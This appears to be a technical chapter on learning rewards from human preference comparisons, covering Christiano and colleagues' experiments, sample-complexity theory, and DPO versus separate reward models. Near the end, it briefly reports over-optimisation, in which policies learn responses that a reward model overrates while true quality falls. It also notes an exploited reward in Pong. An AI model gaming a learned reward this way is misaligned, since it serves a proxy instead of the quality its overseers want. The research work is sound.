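The first experiments used tasks with a known reward, which the team hid from the system but could use to measure its success. Contractors read a short description of the task and then compared clips, taking three to five seconds for each answer. In other runs, a program chose the clip with the higher true reward.

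| Task | Human comparisons | Result with human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Usually slightly less effective than simulated answers |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most games |
| Hopper backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
| Half-Cheetah on one leg | 800 | Moves forward on one leg |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Stays level for much of a run, but changes of background confuse it |

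On the robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, although results varied more from run to run. With 1,400 simulated answers, the system did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave better guidance because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes shortly before success.

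Human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as simulated ones, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human answers did clearly better. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and that guidance helped more than the bonus for uprightness in the official reward, so the advantage came partly from the person who wrote the instructions.

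The Atari games were harder. On BeamRider and Pong, training with 3,300 simulated answers matched or came close to training on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert, the system eventually came close to that level but learned more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout it never reached it. Training with 5,500 human answers often worked about as well as training with 40% fewer simulated ones, or about 3,300. The team lists errors, disagreements between contractors and uneven working hours as possible reasons the human answers were less useful. Uneven hours matter because answers given in a burst cover only what the policy is doing at that moment.

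Results on two games show how much the system's learning depends on what raters can see in a short clip. With human answers, the system never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, it learned more from human answers than an ordinary algorithm did from the true reward. Random driving rarely overtakes a car, so an untrained system can learn almost nothing from the true reward, but the raters also rewarded progress towards overtaking.

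These comparisons between people and programs are rough. Each human result comes from a single run, while each simulated result is an average of three or five. The researchers themselves answered the questions for two of the robot tasks and for all three new behaviours, including the 900 for the backflip, and they knew how the system would use their answers.

Christiano and colleagues used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues but less than ten times as much human time, because their raters watched clips of a second or two instead of whole trajectories. The number of comparisons is a poor measure of the work involved unless we also know the length of what people watched.

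The team then removed parts of the method one at a time, using simulated answers. Collecting all the comparisons at the start worked badly, and in Pong it led to endless rallies. Comparing single frames instead of clips also did much worse on the robot tasks, and would have needed many more comparisons to reach the same results.

Choosing questions by disagreement did not always beat choosing random pairs, plausibly because the variance measures how unsure the models are but does not measure how useful the answer would be. Three models may disagree strongly about which of two falls is worse, but the answer is of little use to a robot that has learned to stand. The expected utility of selection avoids such questions, because neither fall could become the best trajectory. Christiano and colleagues, citing Akrour's work, wrote that questions should ideally be chosen by the expected value of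 their answers, but left this to future work. Later methods for robot control reduced the number of comparisons in several other ways. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) first trained the policy to imitate human players, then improved it with a reward model trained on both demonstrations and comparisons.

A neural reward model is also hard to inspect. Nobody can read off how much forward movement is worth from a network, as they can from a model with two weights. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a tree, which applies simple rules, such as whether a feature is above some threshold, to sort each step into one of about 20 groups with a fixed reward each. A group's reward is the average score of the trajectories that pass through it, weighted by how long each spends there. On simulated aircraft-handling tasks,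 these trees did broadly as well as neural networks, and a person can read the whole reward on one page.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Many different rewards predict exactly the same answers. Whether this matters depends on whether they also lead to the same policy.

Adding a constant to the reward of every step is harmless if all runs have the same length, because every policy's total rises by the same amount. But if the policy affects when a run ends, the constant can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot can leave a maze in 10 steps for a total reward of 5, or wander for 100 steps for a total of 3. With an extra 0.1 per step, the totals become 6 and 13, so wandering is now the best policy. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot distinguish these two rewards. Comparing the two complete runs can, because the rater presumably prefers the robot that gets out, which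 fits only the original reward.

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by preventing runs from ending early, which let them set the average reward to zero. Bewley and colleagues fixed the constant by requiring the estimated total rewards of all trajectories to be either at least zero, with the lowest at zero, or at most zero, with the highest at zero. The designer makes this choice rather than learning it from the rater. If the policy can end the run, negative rewards encourage it to finish quickly and positive rewards encourage it to carry on.

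The scale of the reward is also uncertain. If a rater never errs, doubling every reward leaves all her answers the same. If she does err, the Bradley–Terry model can estimate the size of the rewards relative to her noise, but it can't distinguish large rewards judged carelessly from small ones judged carefully. The scale doesn't change which policy earns the most reward, but it matters once training adds a second term, such as a bonus for randomness or a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, because doubling the reward then has the same effect as halving that term's weight. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a fixed spread, and chose a different spread for Atari than for the robots so that the usual settings would still work.

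Comparing longer clips helps show the relative sizes of rewards. Suppose three kinds of step are worth 0, 3 and 5. An infallible rater who compares single steps reveals only their order, so values of 0, 1 and 100 would fit her answers equally well. If she also compares two steps worth 3 with one worth 5 and one worth 0, she prefers the first pair, 6 to 5. This rules out 0, 1 and 100, because those values would make the second pair better. A policy's choice between many modest steps and a few excellent ones depends on this information.

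Some differences between rewards change the speed of learning but not the best policy. For example, a reward might include a bonus for every centimetre a robot climbs and subtract the same amount for every centimetre it descends. Over complete runs that start at one fixed height and finish at another, the bonuses always add up to the same total, so they don't affect which policy is best, and comparisons between such runs can't reveal them. They can still help training a lot by rewarding progress along the way. Short clips end at different heights, so a rater who likes to see progress will put such a bonus into the reward model, much as the Enduro raters did.

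More serious gaps arise when the compared behaviour doesn't vary enough. If every clip in which Hopper moves further forward also shows it upright for longer, the answers may show that the combination is good but not which part the rater cares about. In the two-dimensional picture, all the questions then correspond to nearly the same line, so further answers hardly narrow the wedge. The best policy under one remaining set of weights may stay upright without moving, while the best under another may dive forward and fall. This difference goes unnoticed as long as the policy behaves like the clips, but optimisation tends to separate features that used to go together. New comparisons of the resulting behaviour are the only way to find out which feature the rater wanted.

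Raters can't express a preference about something they can't see, however many comparisons they make. The official rewards for the robot tasks include a penalty for large forces at the joints, which Christiano and colleagues removed because these forces are invisible in a video clip. On a real robot, where large forces wear out the motors, a designer would have to show the forces to the rater or write that part of the reward by hand.

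## How many comparisons theory says are needed

Whether learning from comparisons is harder than learning from numeric rewards, and by how much, depends on the assumptions. In several settings, the best known guarantees for the two are about the same, even though a comparison carries at most one bit of information and a numeric reward can carry many. In others, feedback on whole trajectories requires exponentially more data than feedback on each step, whether the feedback is a comparison or a numeric total.

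### A counting limit

Suppose a learner has to find the best of 1,000 candidates, any of which may be best. Nine yes-or-no answers have only 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations, too few to distinguish 1,000 candidates. Ten answers have 1,024, so the learner needs at least 10, even if the rater never makes a mistake.

An answer that is right only 75% of the time is worth much less than one bit. If p is the chance that it is right, it carries at most

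$$1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p) \log_2 (1-p) = 1 - 0.311 - 0.5 = 0.189 \text{ bits}$$

Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 1000 ≈ 9.97 bits. At 0.189 bits per answer, the learner needs at least 9.97/0.189 ≈ 53 answers. If it is allowed to pick the wrong candidate 5% of the time, the minimum falls only to 49.

This limit allows any yes-or-no question, including "is the best candidate in the first half of the list?". Asking which of two candidates is better is much narrower. To find the best of 1,000 unrelated candidates, even a perfect rater has to make 999 comparisons, because every candidate except the best must lose at least once. Structure among the candidates can reduce the number to 10. Suppose they are settings of a dial, and quality rises to a single peak and then falls. Comparing two neighbouring settings in the middle shows which side the peak is on, so each answer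 halves the list.

Ranking all the candidates takes more comparisons than finding the best one. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders, so ranking them takes at least 22 comparisons, even if every answer is correct. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the number of comparisons needed to rank K items grows as K log K if the learner chooses its pairs well, as sorting algorithms do, and as K² log K if the pairs are random. The paper bases the rate for random pairs on how many draws it takes for every pair to come up, which is about 198 on average for ten items. Only the nine pairs of neighbours in the true order have to come up, but that still takes about 127 draws on average.

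### Why lopsided pairs teach little

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each answer provides information p(1 − p) about the score difference, where p is the chance that the better option wins. After n answers, the standard error of the estimated difference is roughly 1/√(n p(1 − p)). The last column of the table allows for two standard errors.

| Score difference | Better option wins | Information, relative to an even pair | Answers needed to estimate the difference to within 0.5 |
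|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 64 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.79 | 81 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 152 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.18 | 354 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1/38 | about 2,400 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1/5,500 | about 350,000 |

One comparison of a pair with a difference of 5 nearly always shows which option is better, but it gives very little information about how much better that option is.

A learner needs many more comparisons when it compares every candidate with the same weak opponent. Suppose two policies score 5 and 6 points above the opponent. They beat it 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and separating these rates by two standard errors takes about 2,000 comparisons per policy. If the learner compares the two policies directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough.

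Lopsided pairs enter the theorems through a worst case. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, assume that a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of d known features and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their algorithm keeps every policy that no other policy clearly beats on the evidence so far. From these, it runs the two whose expected features differ most in directions about which it has little information. The leading term of its regret after T comparisons is of the order of

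$$\kappa \, d \sqrt{T}, \qquad \kappa = \max \frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

where the maximum covers every score difference that the assumptions allow. If differences can reach 1, κ is about 5. If they can reach 5, κ is 150, and if they can reach 10, it is 22,000. The guarantee therefore grows exponentially with the range of the scores, as if every comparison might be as uninformative as the most lopsided one.

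The effect on the number of comparisons is even larger, because an average shortfall of ε per round requires T to be about κ²d²/ε². With 15 features and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms, this is about 580,000 comparisons for differences of up to 1 and about 500 million for differences of up to 5. Apart from κ, the rate is nearly the best possible. Pacchiano and colleagues note that regret of order d√T is unavoidable in the corresponding problem with numeric rewards.

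Recent work avoids the exponential factor by changing what it measures. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes POPO, a method published in 2025 that minimises *preference regret*, the amount by which the policy's win rate against some opponent falls short of the best policy's. Where the curve is flat, a large error in the estimated score changes the win rate very little, so the learner no longer needs precise estimates of large gaps.

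But a policy can have a small preference regret against a weak opponent and still fall far short in score. In the example above, the policy that scores one point lower loses less than half a percentage point of win rate. The opponent therefore has to improve along with the policy. Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of producing the pairs, using an 8-billion-parameter language model and a trained model as the simulated rater. When both responses came from the current policy, the average reward after three rounds was 0.21. When one came from the previous round's policy and the other from the original model, it was −2.63. The win rates of the resulting policies were nearly the same, at 92.5% and 91.7%.

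Their own regret bound still contains a factor exponential in the range of the scores. They also give a version that depends on γ, a measure of how evenly the comparisons cover the features, and describe it as tighter than the worst case. But their assumptions limit γ to at most 1/d, and for those values the new bound is no smaller than the old one, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Guarantees for problems with finitely many states

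Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved what they believe was the first regret guarantee in the field. Their algorithm keeps two posteriors, one for how the environment responds to actions and one for the reward of each action in each state. In every round, it does the following:

1. Draw an environment and a set of rewards from the posteriors, and calculate the best policy for them.
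2. Do the same again with fresh draws.
3. Run both policies and ask the rater which run is better.
4. Update both posteriors.

While the posteriors are wide, the two policies differ a lot and the algorithm explores. As the posteriors narrow, both policies approach the best one.

With S states, A actions and T total steps, the regret is of the order of S√(2AT log A). The proof compares the regret in each round with the information the round provides about the best policy. The square of one policy's regret is eventually at most SA/2 times that information. Runs of h steps allow at most A^(Sh) different policies, so identifying the best one takes at most Sh log A units of information. Because the total information is limited, by the same counting limit again, regret can't keep accumulating at the same rate.

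The guarantee is *asymptotic*, meaning it describes the long run and gives no figure for, say, the first 1,000 comparisons. It also assumes that the chance of preferring a trajectory rises linearly with the score difference, which avoids the flat ends of the logistic curve. In simulation, the method also worked when answers followed the logistic curve. On three small tasks, it was competitive with a similar algorithm that received the numeric reward at every step.

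Xu and colleagues gave the first guarantee for a finite number of comparisons. They assume that when one policy is better than another from some state, its runs win more than half of their comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in value. Total rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their algorithm uses a simulator that can start from any state and works backwards from the last step. In each state, it runs a dueling bandit algorithm to choose among the available actions, each followed by the policy already chosen for the later steps.

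The rate follows from how errors add up. A run has H steps, so to keep the total shortfall below ε, the algorithm can afford an error of only about ε/H at each step. Finding an action that good among A takes about A/(ε/H)² = AH²/ε² comparisons. Over S states, this comes to

$$\frac{H^2 S A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, leaving out logarithms. Without a simulator, the algorithm has to find its own way to each state. It does so by giving itself an artificial reward of 1 for arriving there, a goal that needs no human answers. This takes many more steps in the environment but no more comparisons. In another version, the leading term for steps is smaller by a factor of H/ε, while the number of comparisons is larger by a factor of S/H.

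Xu and colleagues' guarantee requires H²SA/ε² runs, the same number as the best comparable guarantee for numeric rewards when they published. The proven minimum is only SA/ε² comparisons, however, so for runs of H = 100 steps, the guarantee could require 10,000 times as many comparisons as necessary.

Wu and Sun reduce the number of questions by asking only when the uncertainty in the reward gap between two trajectories exceeds a threshold ε. For a score with d weights, the geometry of linear estimation suggests that on the order of d²/ε² pairs will exceed the threshold, however long training lasts, and that each pair below it adds at most about ε to the regret. With two weights and ε = 0.01, that is about 40,000 questions in a million rounds. Halving ε would halve the extra regret but quadruple the number of questions.

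A designer can also ask several raters about each pair. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that with K pairs of runs and M raters for each, regret is at least of the order of √(dHK/M). The corresponding bound on average regret per pair is √(dH/(KM)), which depends on K and M only through KM, the total number of answers. The bound therefore doesn't rule out that four answers about one pair are as useful as one answer about each of four pairs, even though the single pair needs only a quarter of the runs. Total regret also can't fall below the total amount by which the raters depart from the assumed model. If they depart by the same amount on every pair, more comparisons won't bring average regret below that amount.

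### Turning comparisons into rewards

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), Wang, Liu and Jin argue that many preference problems can be reduced to reward-based ones with little extra data. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that the reduction requires suitable conditions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, raters compare each new trajectory many times with one fixed reference trajectory. A win rate of p corresponds to a score difference of log(p/(1 − p)), so a trajectory that wins 73% of the time scores about 1 point above the reference. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that tolerates small errors can then use these differences as total rewards. They are all off by the same constant, the reference's own score, which doesn't matter when all runs have the same length.

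This reduction hardly changes the number of runs, but it can take many comparisons. Measuring a difference of 1 to within 0.1 takes about 2,000 comparisons, and measuring a difference of 5 that precisely takes about 60,000. The reference trajectory should therefore be about as good as the trajectories being measured. Measuring every trajectory separately would be impractical, so the method also needs a reward model that generalizes to new trajectories. If the score has 15 weights, measuring 15 suitably different trajectories is roughly enough, which takes about 30,000 comparisons at about 2,000 each. The number of extra comparisons doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

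Comparisons of whole runs also differ from ordinary rewards in a second way, since most standard algorithms receive a reward after every step. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied this difference separately by giving the learner one number for the whole run. They found that a near-optimal policy takes about

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}} \, d \, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

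runs, where d measures the size of the classes of reward and value functions that the learner considers. C_cov is the *coverability* of the environment. To calculate it, one looks for a single distribution over states and actions that comes as close as possible to covering what every policy does. C_cov is the largest factor by which any policy visits some state and action more often than that distribution does. With a finite number of states and actions, it is at most SA, and it can be much smaller if all policies end up in similar places.

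The same rate holds for Bradley–Terry comparisons, apart from a constant that depends on the scale of the scores, so the flat ends of the logistic curve may still matter. The rate is also within a factor of about H of a comparable guarantee for learning from rewards at every step. The algorithm has to fit its reward model and value estimates together. Chen and colleagues show that if it fits the reward model first, it can get stuck and never collect informative data.

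However, they also prove that learning from whole-run feedback can take exponentially more runs than learning from a reward after each step. Their examples have only two steps, a known environment and a reward that depends on d parameters. About d²/ε² runs are enough to come within ε of the best policy when the learner sees the reward after each step. If it sees only the total, any algorithm needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with d, even to come within 0.1 of the best policy.

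Adding up rewards can destroy information. Suppose, for example, that an action is a direction in d-dimensional space, and x measures how closely it matches a hidden best direction, with x = 1 for a perfect match. The first step gives a reward of x, and the second gives 0.8 − x if that is positive and zero otherwise. A learner that sees both rewards can gradually adjust its direction to increase x. But the total is 0.8 for every direction with x below 0.8, so a learner that sees only totals can't tell which of these directions is closer to the best one, and has to find one with x above 0.8 by chance. In 20 dimensions, about one random direction in 150,000 is that close, and in 40 dimensions, fewer than one in five billion is.

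Comparisons do not help in this example because almost every pair of runs looks equally good. The difficulty comes from judging the run as a whole, so it would remain if each run received a numeric score instead. It disappears if the run's total reward is a weighted sum of known features, as Pacchiano and colleagues assume. Whether comparisons are "inherently harder" to learn from than rewards therefore depends on whether the rewards are given once per run or at every step. The strongest results showing that comparisons are about as good as rewards assume one reward per run. Learning from either of these can be exponentially harder than learning from a reward at every step.

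### Coverage and pessimism

The guarantees so far apply when the learner can choose what to try next. With a fixed set of comparisons, it can't fill gaps in the data. Suppose a reward model has two weights, one for time spent upright and one for distance moved. In 400 comparisons, the clips differ only in time upright, by 0.5, and in 4 they differ only in distance, also by 0.5. A standard measure of how well the data cover each feature is the sum of the squared differences, which is 400 × 0.25 = 100 for time upright and 4 × 0.25 = 1 for distance. The uncertainty about each weight is inversely proportional to the square root of this sum, so it is ten times as large for distance.

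Suppose the estimates are 1.0 ± 0.1 for time upright and 1.3 ± 1 for distance, and the learner must choose between a policy that adds one unit of time upright and one that adds one unit of distance. The estimates alone favor distance. A learner that collects data online also has a good reason to choose distance, since its true value could be as high as 2.3 and the next comparisons will show whether it is. Many online algorithms therefore add the uncertainty to the estimate. With a fixed dataset, no further comparisons will correct a mistake, so a *pessimistic* learner subtracts the uncertainty. The scores are then 0.9 for time upright and 0.3 for distance, and it chooses the policy that stays upright.

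Pessimism reduces the coverage that a guarantee requires. A pessimistic learner chooses the policy with the highest lower estimate. If the true weights lie within the stated ranges, the chosen policy is worth at least its lower estimate, and any other policy's true value is at most twice its uncertainty above its own lower estimate. The learner's shortfall against any other policy is therefore at most twice the uncertainty about that other policy, so the data only have to cover one good policy well. A learner that chooses the policy with the highest estimated value, without allowing for uncertainty, needs data on every policy it might choose by mistake. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023) proved guarantees of this kind for comparisons with linear scores, and Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) proved them for general classes of reward function. Because comparisons reveal only differences, the learner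 has to use a lower estimate of each policy's advantage over some reference.

Pessimism can't supply information about good behaviour that is missing from the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound, in terms of coverage and dimension, for every method that uses only comparisons sampled from a fixed policy, including DPO. It also describes earlier proofs that in the worst case, even an online learner needs about as many samples as it takes to see the best response once. With the usual penalty weight of β = 0.1, a response that the starting policy gives once in 22,000 attempts makes up half of the ideal policy's output if it has a reward advantage of 1. The worst case has only two possible responses. If there are responses of intermediate quality, online training can gradually make better ones more likely.

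A method can also combine fixed data with new questions. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) starts posterior sampling from an existing set of comparisons and models how competent each rater was. Agnihotri bounds the expected shortfall of the final policy and describes the bound as the first of its kind for preference-based reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues had already bounded the final policy's shortfall, but their bound holds with high probability rather than in expectation, and their method does not use earlier data.

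### The bounds and real problems

The main results leave gaps between what is enough and what is provably necessary:

| Setting | Enough, in theory | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| S states, A actions, H steps (Xu and colleagues) | H²SA/ε² comparisons | SA/ε² comparisons |
| Score linear in d features (Pacchiano and colleagues) | Regret of κd√T, plus terms for learning the environment | Regret of d√T |
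| General reward functions (Chen and colleagues) | C_cov dH³/ε² runs, times a constant that depends on the scale of the scores | Exponential in d for some two-step problems |

These are worst-case results, and real tasks can need far fewer comparisons. Novoseller and colleagues' version of Mountain Car has 100 combinations of position and speed, 3 actions and up to 500 steps. The analysis by Xu and colleagues treats the same combination at different times as different states, which makes 50,000 states. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is 15 million comparisons and the guarantee is nearly 4 trillion. Akrour and colleagues' algorithm learned Mountain Car from about 15 comparisons, and Wilson and colleagues' algorithm learned it from 50.

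Their results are consistent with the lower bound, which applies to the hardest problem of that size, where an answer about one state gives no information about any other. In Mountain Car, the best push is usually the same in neighbouring states, so a policy with a few dozen parameters is enough. The answers also came from programs, and Akrour and colleagues did much of the search in simulation.

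The experiments by Xu and colleagues show how much the number of comparisons needed depends on noise. On a four-by-four grid where moves go only right or down, their algorithm almost always found the best route when answers were nearly error-free. It was allowed at most 120 runs, enough for 60 comparisons, while the formula gives nearly 10,000. The counting limit is 5, because there are only 20 possible routes. When answers were much noisier, the results varied widely. At that noise level, the better of two routes that differed by one reward square would win 58% of comparisons. By Hoeffding's inequality, identifying the better route with 95% confidence would take about 270 comparisons for that pair alone.

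Bounds that depend on the particular problem should come closer to practice. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves one for a learner that chooses its own questions under the Bradley–Terry model. This bound depends on the true weights and the features of the available pairs, but comparing it with an algorithm's performance still involves a factor that depends on the largest score difference. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites a result in which the number of comparisons a reward model needs depends on two quantities, the margin between the compared options and how well the compared pairs connect with one another. If raters only compare short answers with short ones and long answers with long ones, no number of comparisons will show whether they prefer a short answer to a long one, unless the reward model assumes some link between the two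 groups.

The formulas are even harder to apply to language models. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, and telling them all apart would take 16 billion error-free comparisons. Training needs far fewer because it starts from a model that already gives reasonable responses and because many settings behave alike, so the comparisons only have to settle the remaining differences. The theorems assume that the number of these differences is known, and express it through S, A or d, but for a large neural network it is unknown.

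## Whether a separate reward model saves comparisons

Developers with a fixed set of comparisons can train the policy on them directly, or fit a reward model first and optimise the policy against it. The bounds above don't show which approach needs fewer comparisons. With language models, fitting a reward model first has often produced better policies from the same comparisons, although in theory the two approaches can be equivalent.

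### When both routes lead to the same policy

As the derivation of DPO showed, every policy implies a reward under which it is the best policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, consider a reward model that can represent exactly the rewards implied by the available policies. Fitting this model selects the implied reward that makes the rater's answers most probable, and reinforcement learning then finds the policy that implies that reward. Training the policy directly reaches the same policy, because it selects the one whose implied reward makes the rater's answers most probable.

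If the rater prefers response A to response B in 73% of comparisons, a reward model fits this with a score difference of 1. With a penalty weight of β = 0.5, the best policy under that reward multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by e^(1/0.5) ≈ 7.4. DPO makes β times the difference in log-ratios equal to 1, which also multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

The theorem assumes the Bradley–Terry model, exact optimisation at every stage, and a bonus for randomness in place of a reference policy. A second version includes the reference policy but also assumes that the policy class contains the policies that fit the answers best among all possible policies. Both versions hold for any number of comparisons, whatever they cover. The two routes have the same set of solutions, but if several policies fit equally well, each route may pick a different one.

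A reward model also can't add information about the rater beyond what is in the answers it was trained on, and neither can the labels it gives to new responses. If it labels a million new pairs after training on 10,000 human answers, the policy's information about the rater still comes from those 10,000 answers. A reward model can therefore save comparisons only by making better use of the answers.

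### Judging may be easier to learn than acting

Swamy and colleagues nevertheless found that a separate reward model helped, in an experiment designed to rule out the obvious explanations. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts with and without a separate reward model. Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model, used the same human comparisons and trained the policy with DPO. The reward model was the same network with one extra output layer. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage version clearly won, although it took no more training steps. A round of this training also improved a policy that had already finished ordinary DPO, without any new human comparisons.

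The team then tested several explanations for the reward model's advantage. Nearly tripling the number of posts barely changed the win rate, though it should have helped if the extra machine-labelled pairs simply made optimisation easier. The reward model also still improved the DPO policy when all the compared summaries came from a single model, though the advantage should have disappeared with such narrow data if it depended on variety.

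However, the reward models predicted held-out answers better than the directly trained policies did. They were also better at picking the best of many new summaries, including summaries the DPO policy itself wrote. Picking among a policy's own summaries with its implied reward could improve its output, but picking with a separate reward model improved it significantly more.

Swamy and colleagues conclude that judging a summary is simpler to learn than writing one. In their maze example, a reward model only has to learn that routes which reach the exit without passing through a wall are better than all others, while a policy learned directly from comparisons has to learn the right turn at every junction. Reinforcement learning can work out those turns from the reward, using computation instead of more comparisons.

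When the two classes match, there are as many possible rewards as policies, so this argument must also assume that training needs fewer examples to find simple functions than complicated ones, even in a large network. Under that assumption, the two-stage route searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to direct training restricted to those policies, provided the policy class contains the best policy for the fitted reward and the restricted policy's implied reward is itself simple. The proof doesn't show how many comparisons the restriction saves, or that real networks learn simple rewards from fewer examples.

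Two further experiments support the explanation, though other explanations also fit the results. In one, summaries were only two words long, so writing them was hardly more complex than judging them, and the reward model added about one percentage point at best. But there are also far fewer plausible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed set of comparisons covers them better. In the other experiment, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can write a top-scoring summary by copying it. The reward model added nothing here, but that may be because it could not learn the rule for new posts.

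When Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons, the two-stage version stayed 10 to 12 percentage points ahead. This is the closest published result to an answer, but it measures the difference in quality for a given number of comparisons, not the number of comparisons saved. A 10-point lead would be worth about three times as many comparisons if each tenfold increase in comparisons raised DPO's win rate by 20 points, but a hundred times as many if each raised it by only 5.

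### A proof with sparse rewards

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that a separate reward model saves comparisons in one small problem. Each response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. A reward model has to learn those k weights. A policy that chooses the first token must also account for how the response is likely to continue, which depends on the reference model and can involve all d features.

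When only k of d features matter, the squared error of the reward model's score differences after n comparisons is on the order of (k log d)/n, while for DPO it is at least on the order of d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 69, so the reward model's error could be about 14 times smaller. The proof assumes that both methods are given the weights for the second token.

A more serious limitation is that the smaller error requires an estimator that allows at most k nonzero weights, which generally means searching through combinations of features. For a method that is practical to compute, the guarantee is only √(k log d/n). The lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least about d², or a million comparisons in this example. With that many comparisons, leaving out constants, the upper bound on the practical method's error is 0.008 and the lower bound on DPO's is 0.001,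 so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for the practical method. Ordinary reward-model training doesn't look for sparse weights in either way.

Shi and colleagues find no difference in the number of comparisons needed if both the reward and the policy are linear in features of the whole response. The earlier *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) compared the two routes for linear rewards and a similar class of policies. Shi and colleagues give its rates after n comparisons as √(d_R/n) for the two-stage route and d_P/n for DPO, where d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy parameters. With 100 reward parameters and 100 policy parameters, DPO's rate is smaller after about 100 comparisons. The two analyses measure different things, because the earlier paper judges a policy by its reward alone, while Shi and colleagues subtract the penalty for leaving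 the reference policy.

In an experiment with a 774-million-parameter model and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, Shi and colleagues found that separate reward models predicted preferences better than DPO did as comparisons became scarcer. This finding agrees with Swamy and colleagues' results on prediction, but the experiment didn't test the final policies.

### Models that can't represent the right answer

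The two routes can also differ when comparisons are unlimited. A model is *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters gives the right answer. In practice, the reward model and the policy often have different capacities. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. Shi and colleagues work out which route wins in each case, assuming Bradley–Terry answers, unlimited data and exact optimisation, and scoring each policy by its true reward minus the penalty:

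| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy class represent the ideal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both routes find the ideal policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if the two classes match; otherwise either can win |

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of how DPO can fail in the second case. Three responses, Good, Best and Poor, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At the start, θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2.

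Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between Good and Poor. Good wins 73% of them, and with β = 2, DPO matches this by setting θ to 0.5. But raising the probability of Good this way also lowers that of Best to 0.19, and the average reward drops to 1.88. More comparisons in the same proportions won't help. A reward model with a separate score for each response would learn all three rewards, given enough comparisons that include Best. Optimising the policy against it would move θ to about −0.33, raising the probability of Best to 0.45 and the average reward to 2.13. Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss to account for reward differences that the policy can't represent. They report that it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

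The reverse failure occurs when the reward model is too simple. For example, if it can score only a response's length, optimising against it can't recover the rater's other preferences, which a flexible policy could have learned directly. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, because the policy must learn a more complicated function.

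Their experiments agree with the table. Two-stage training did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and an online version of DPO did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model. However, these experiments don't hold the number of comparisons fixed. In the first, the two-stage method was given the true reward, as if its reward model were perfect.

Misspecification may explain why earlier studies disagree about whether a separate reward model helps. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared DPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on many datasets. Shi and colleagues cite it as evidence that two-stage training can do better when the reward model is good. They attribute DPO's better results in the original DPO paper to PPO's reward model being small and briefly trained. Asghari, Chute and colleagues reported in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*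 (2026) that the methods they tried without a reward model were not competitive.

### Optimising too hard

A well-known problem with the two-stage route is *over-optimisation*. As the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, the learned score keeps rising while the true quality levels off and then falls.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with a simulated rater. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised against them using reinforcement learning and *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

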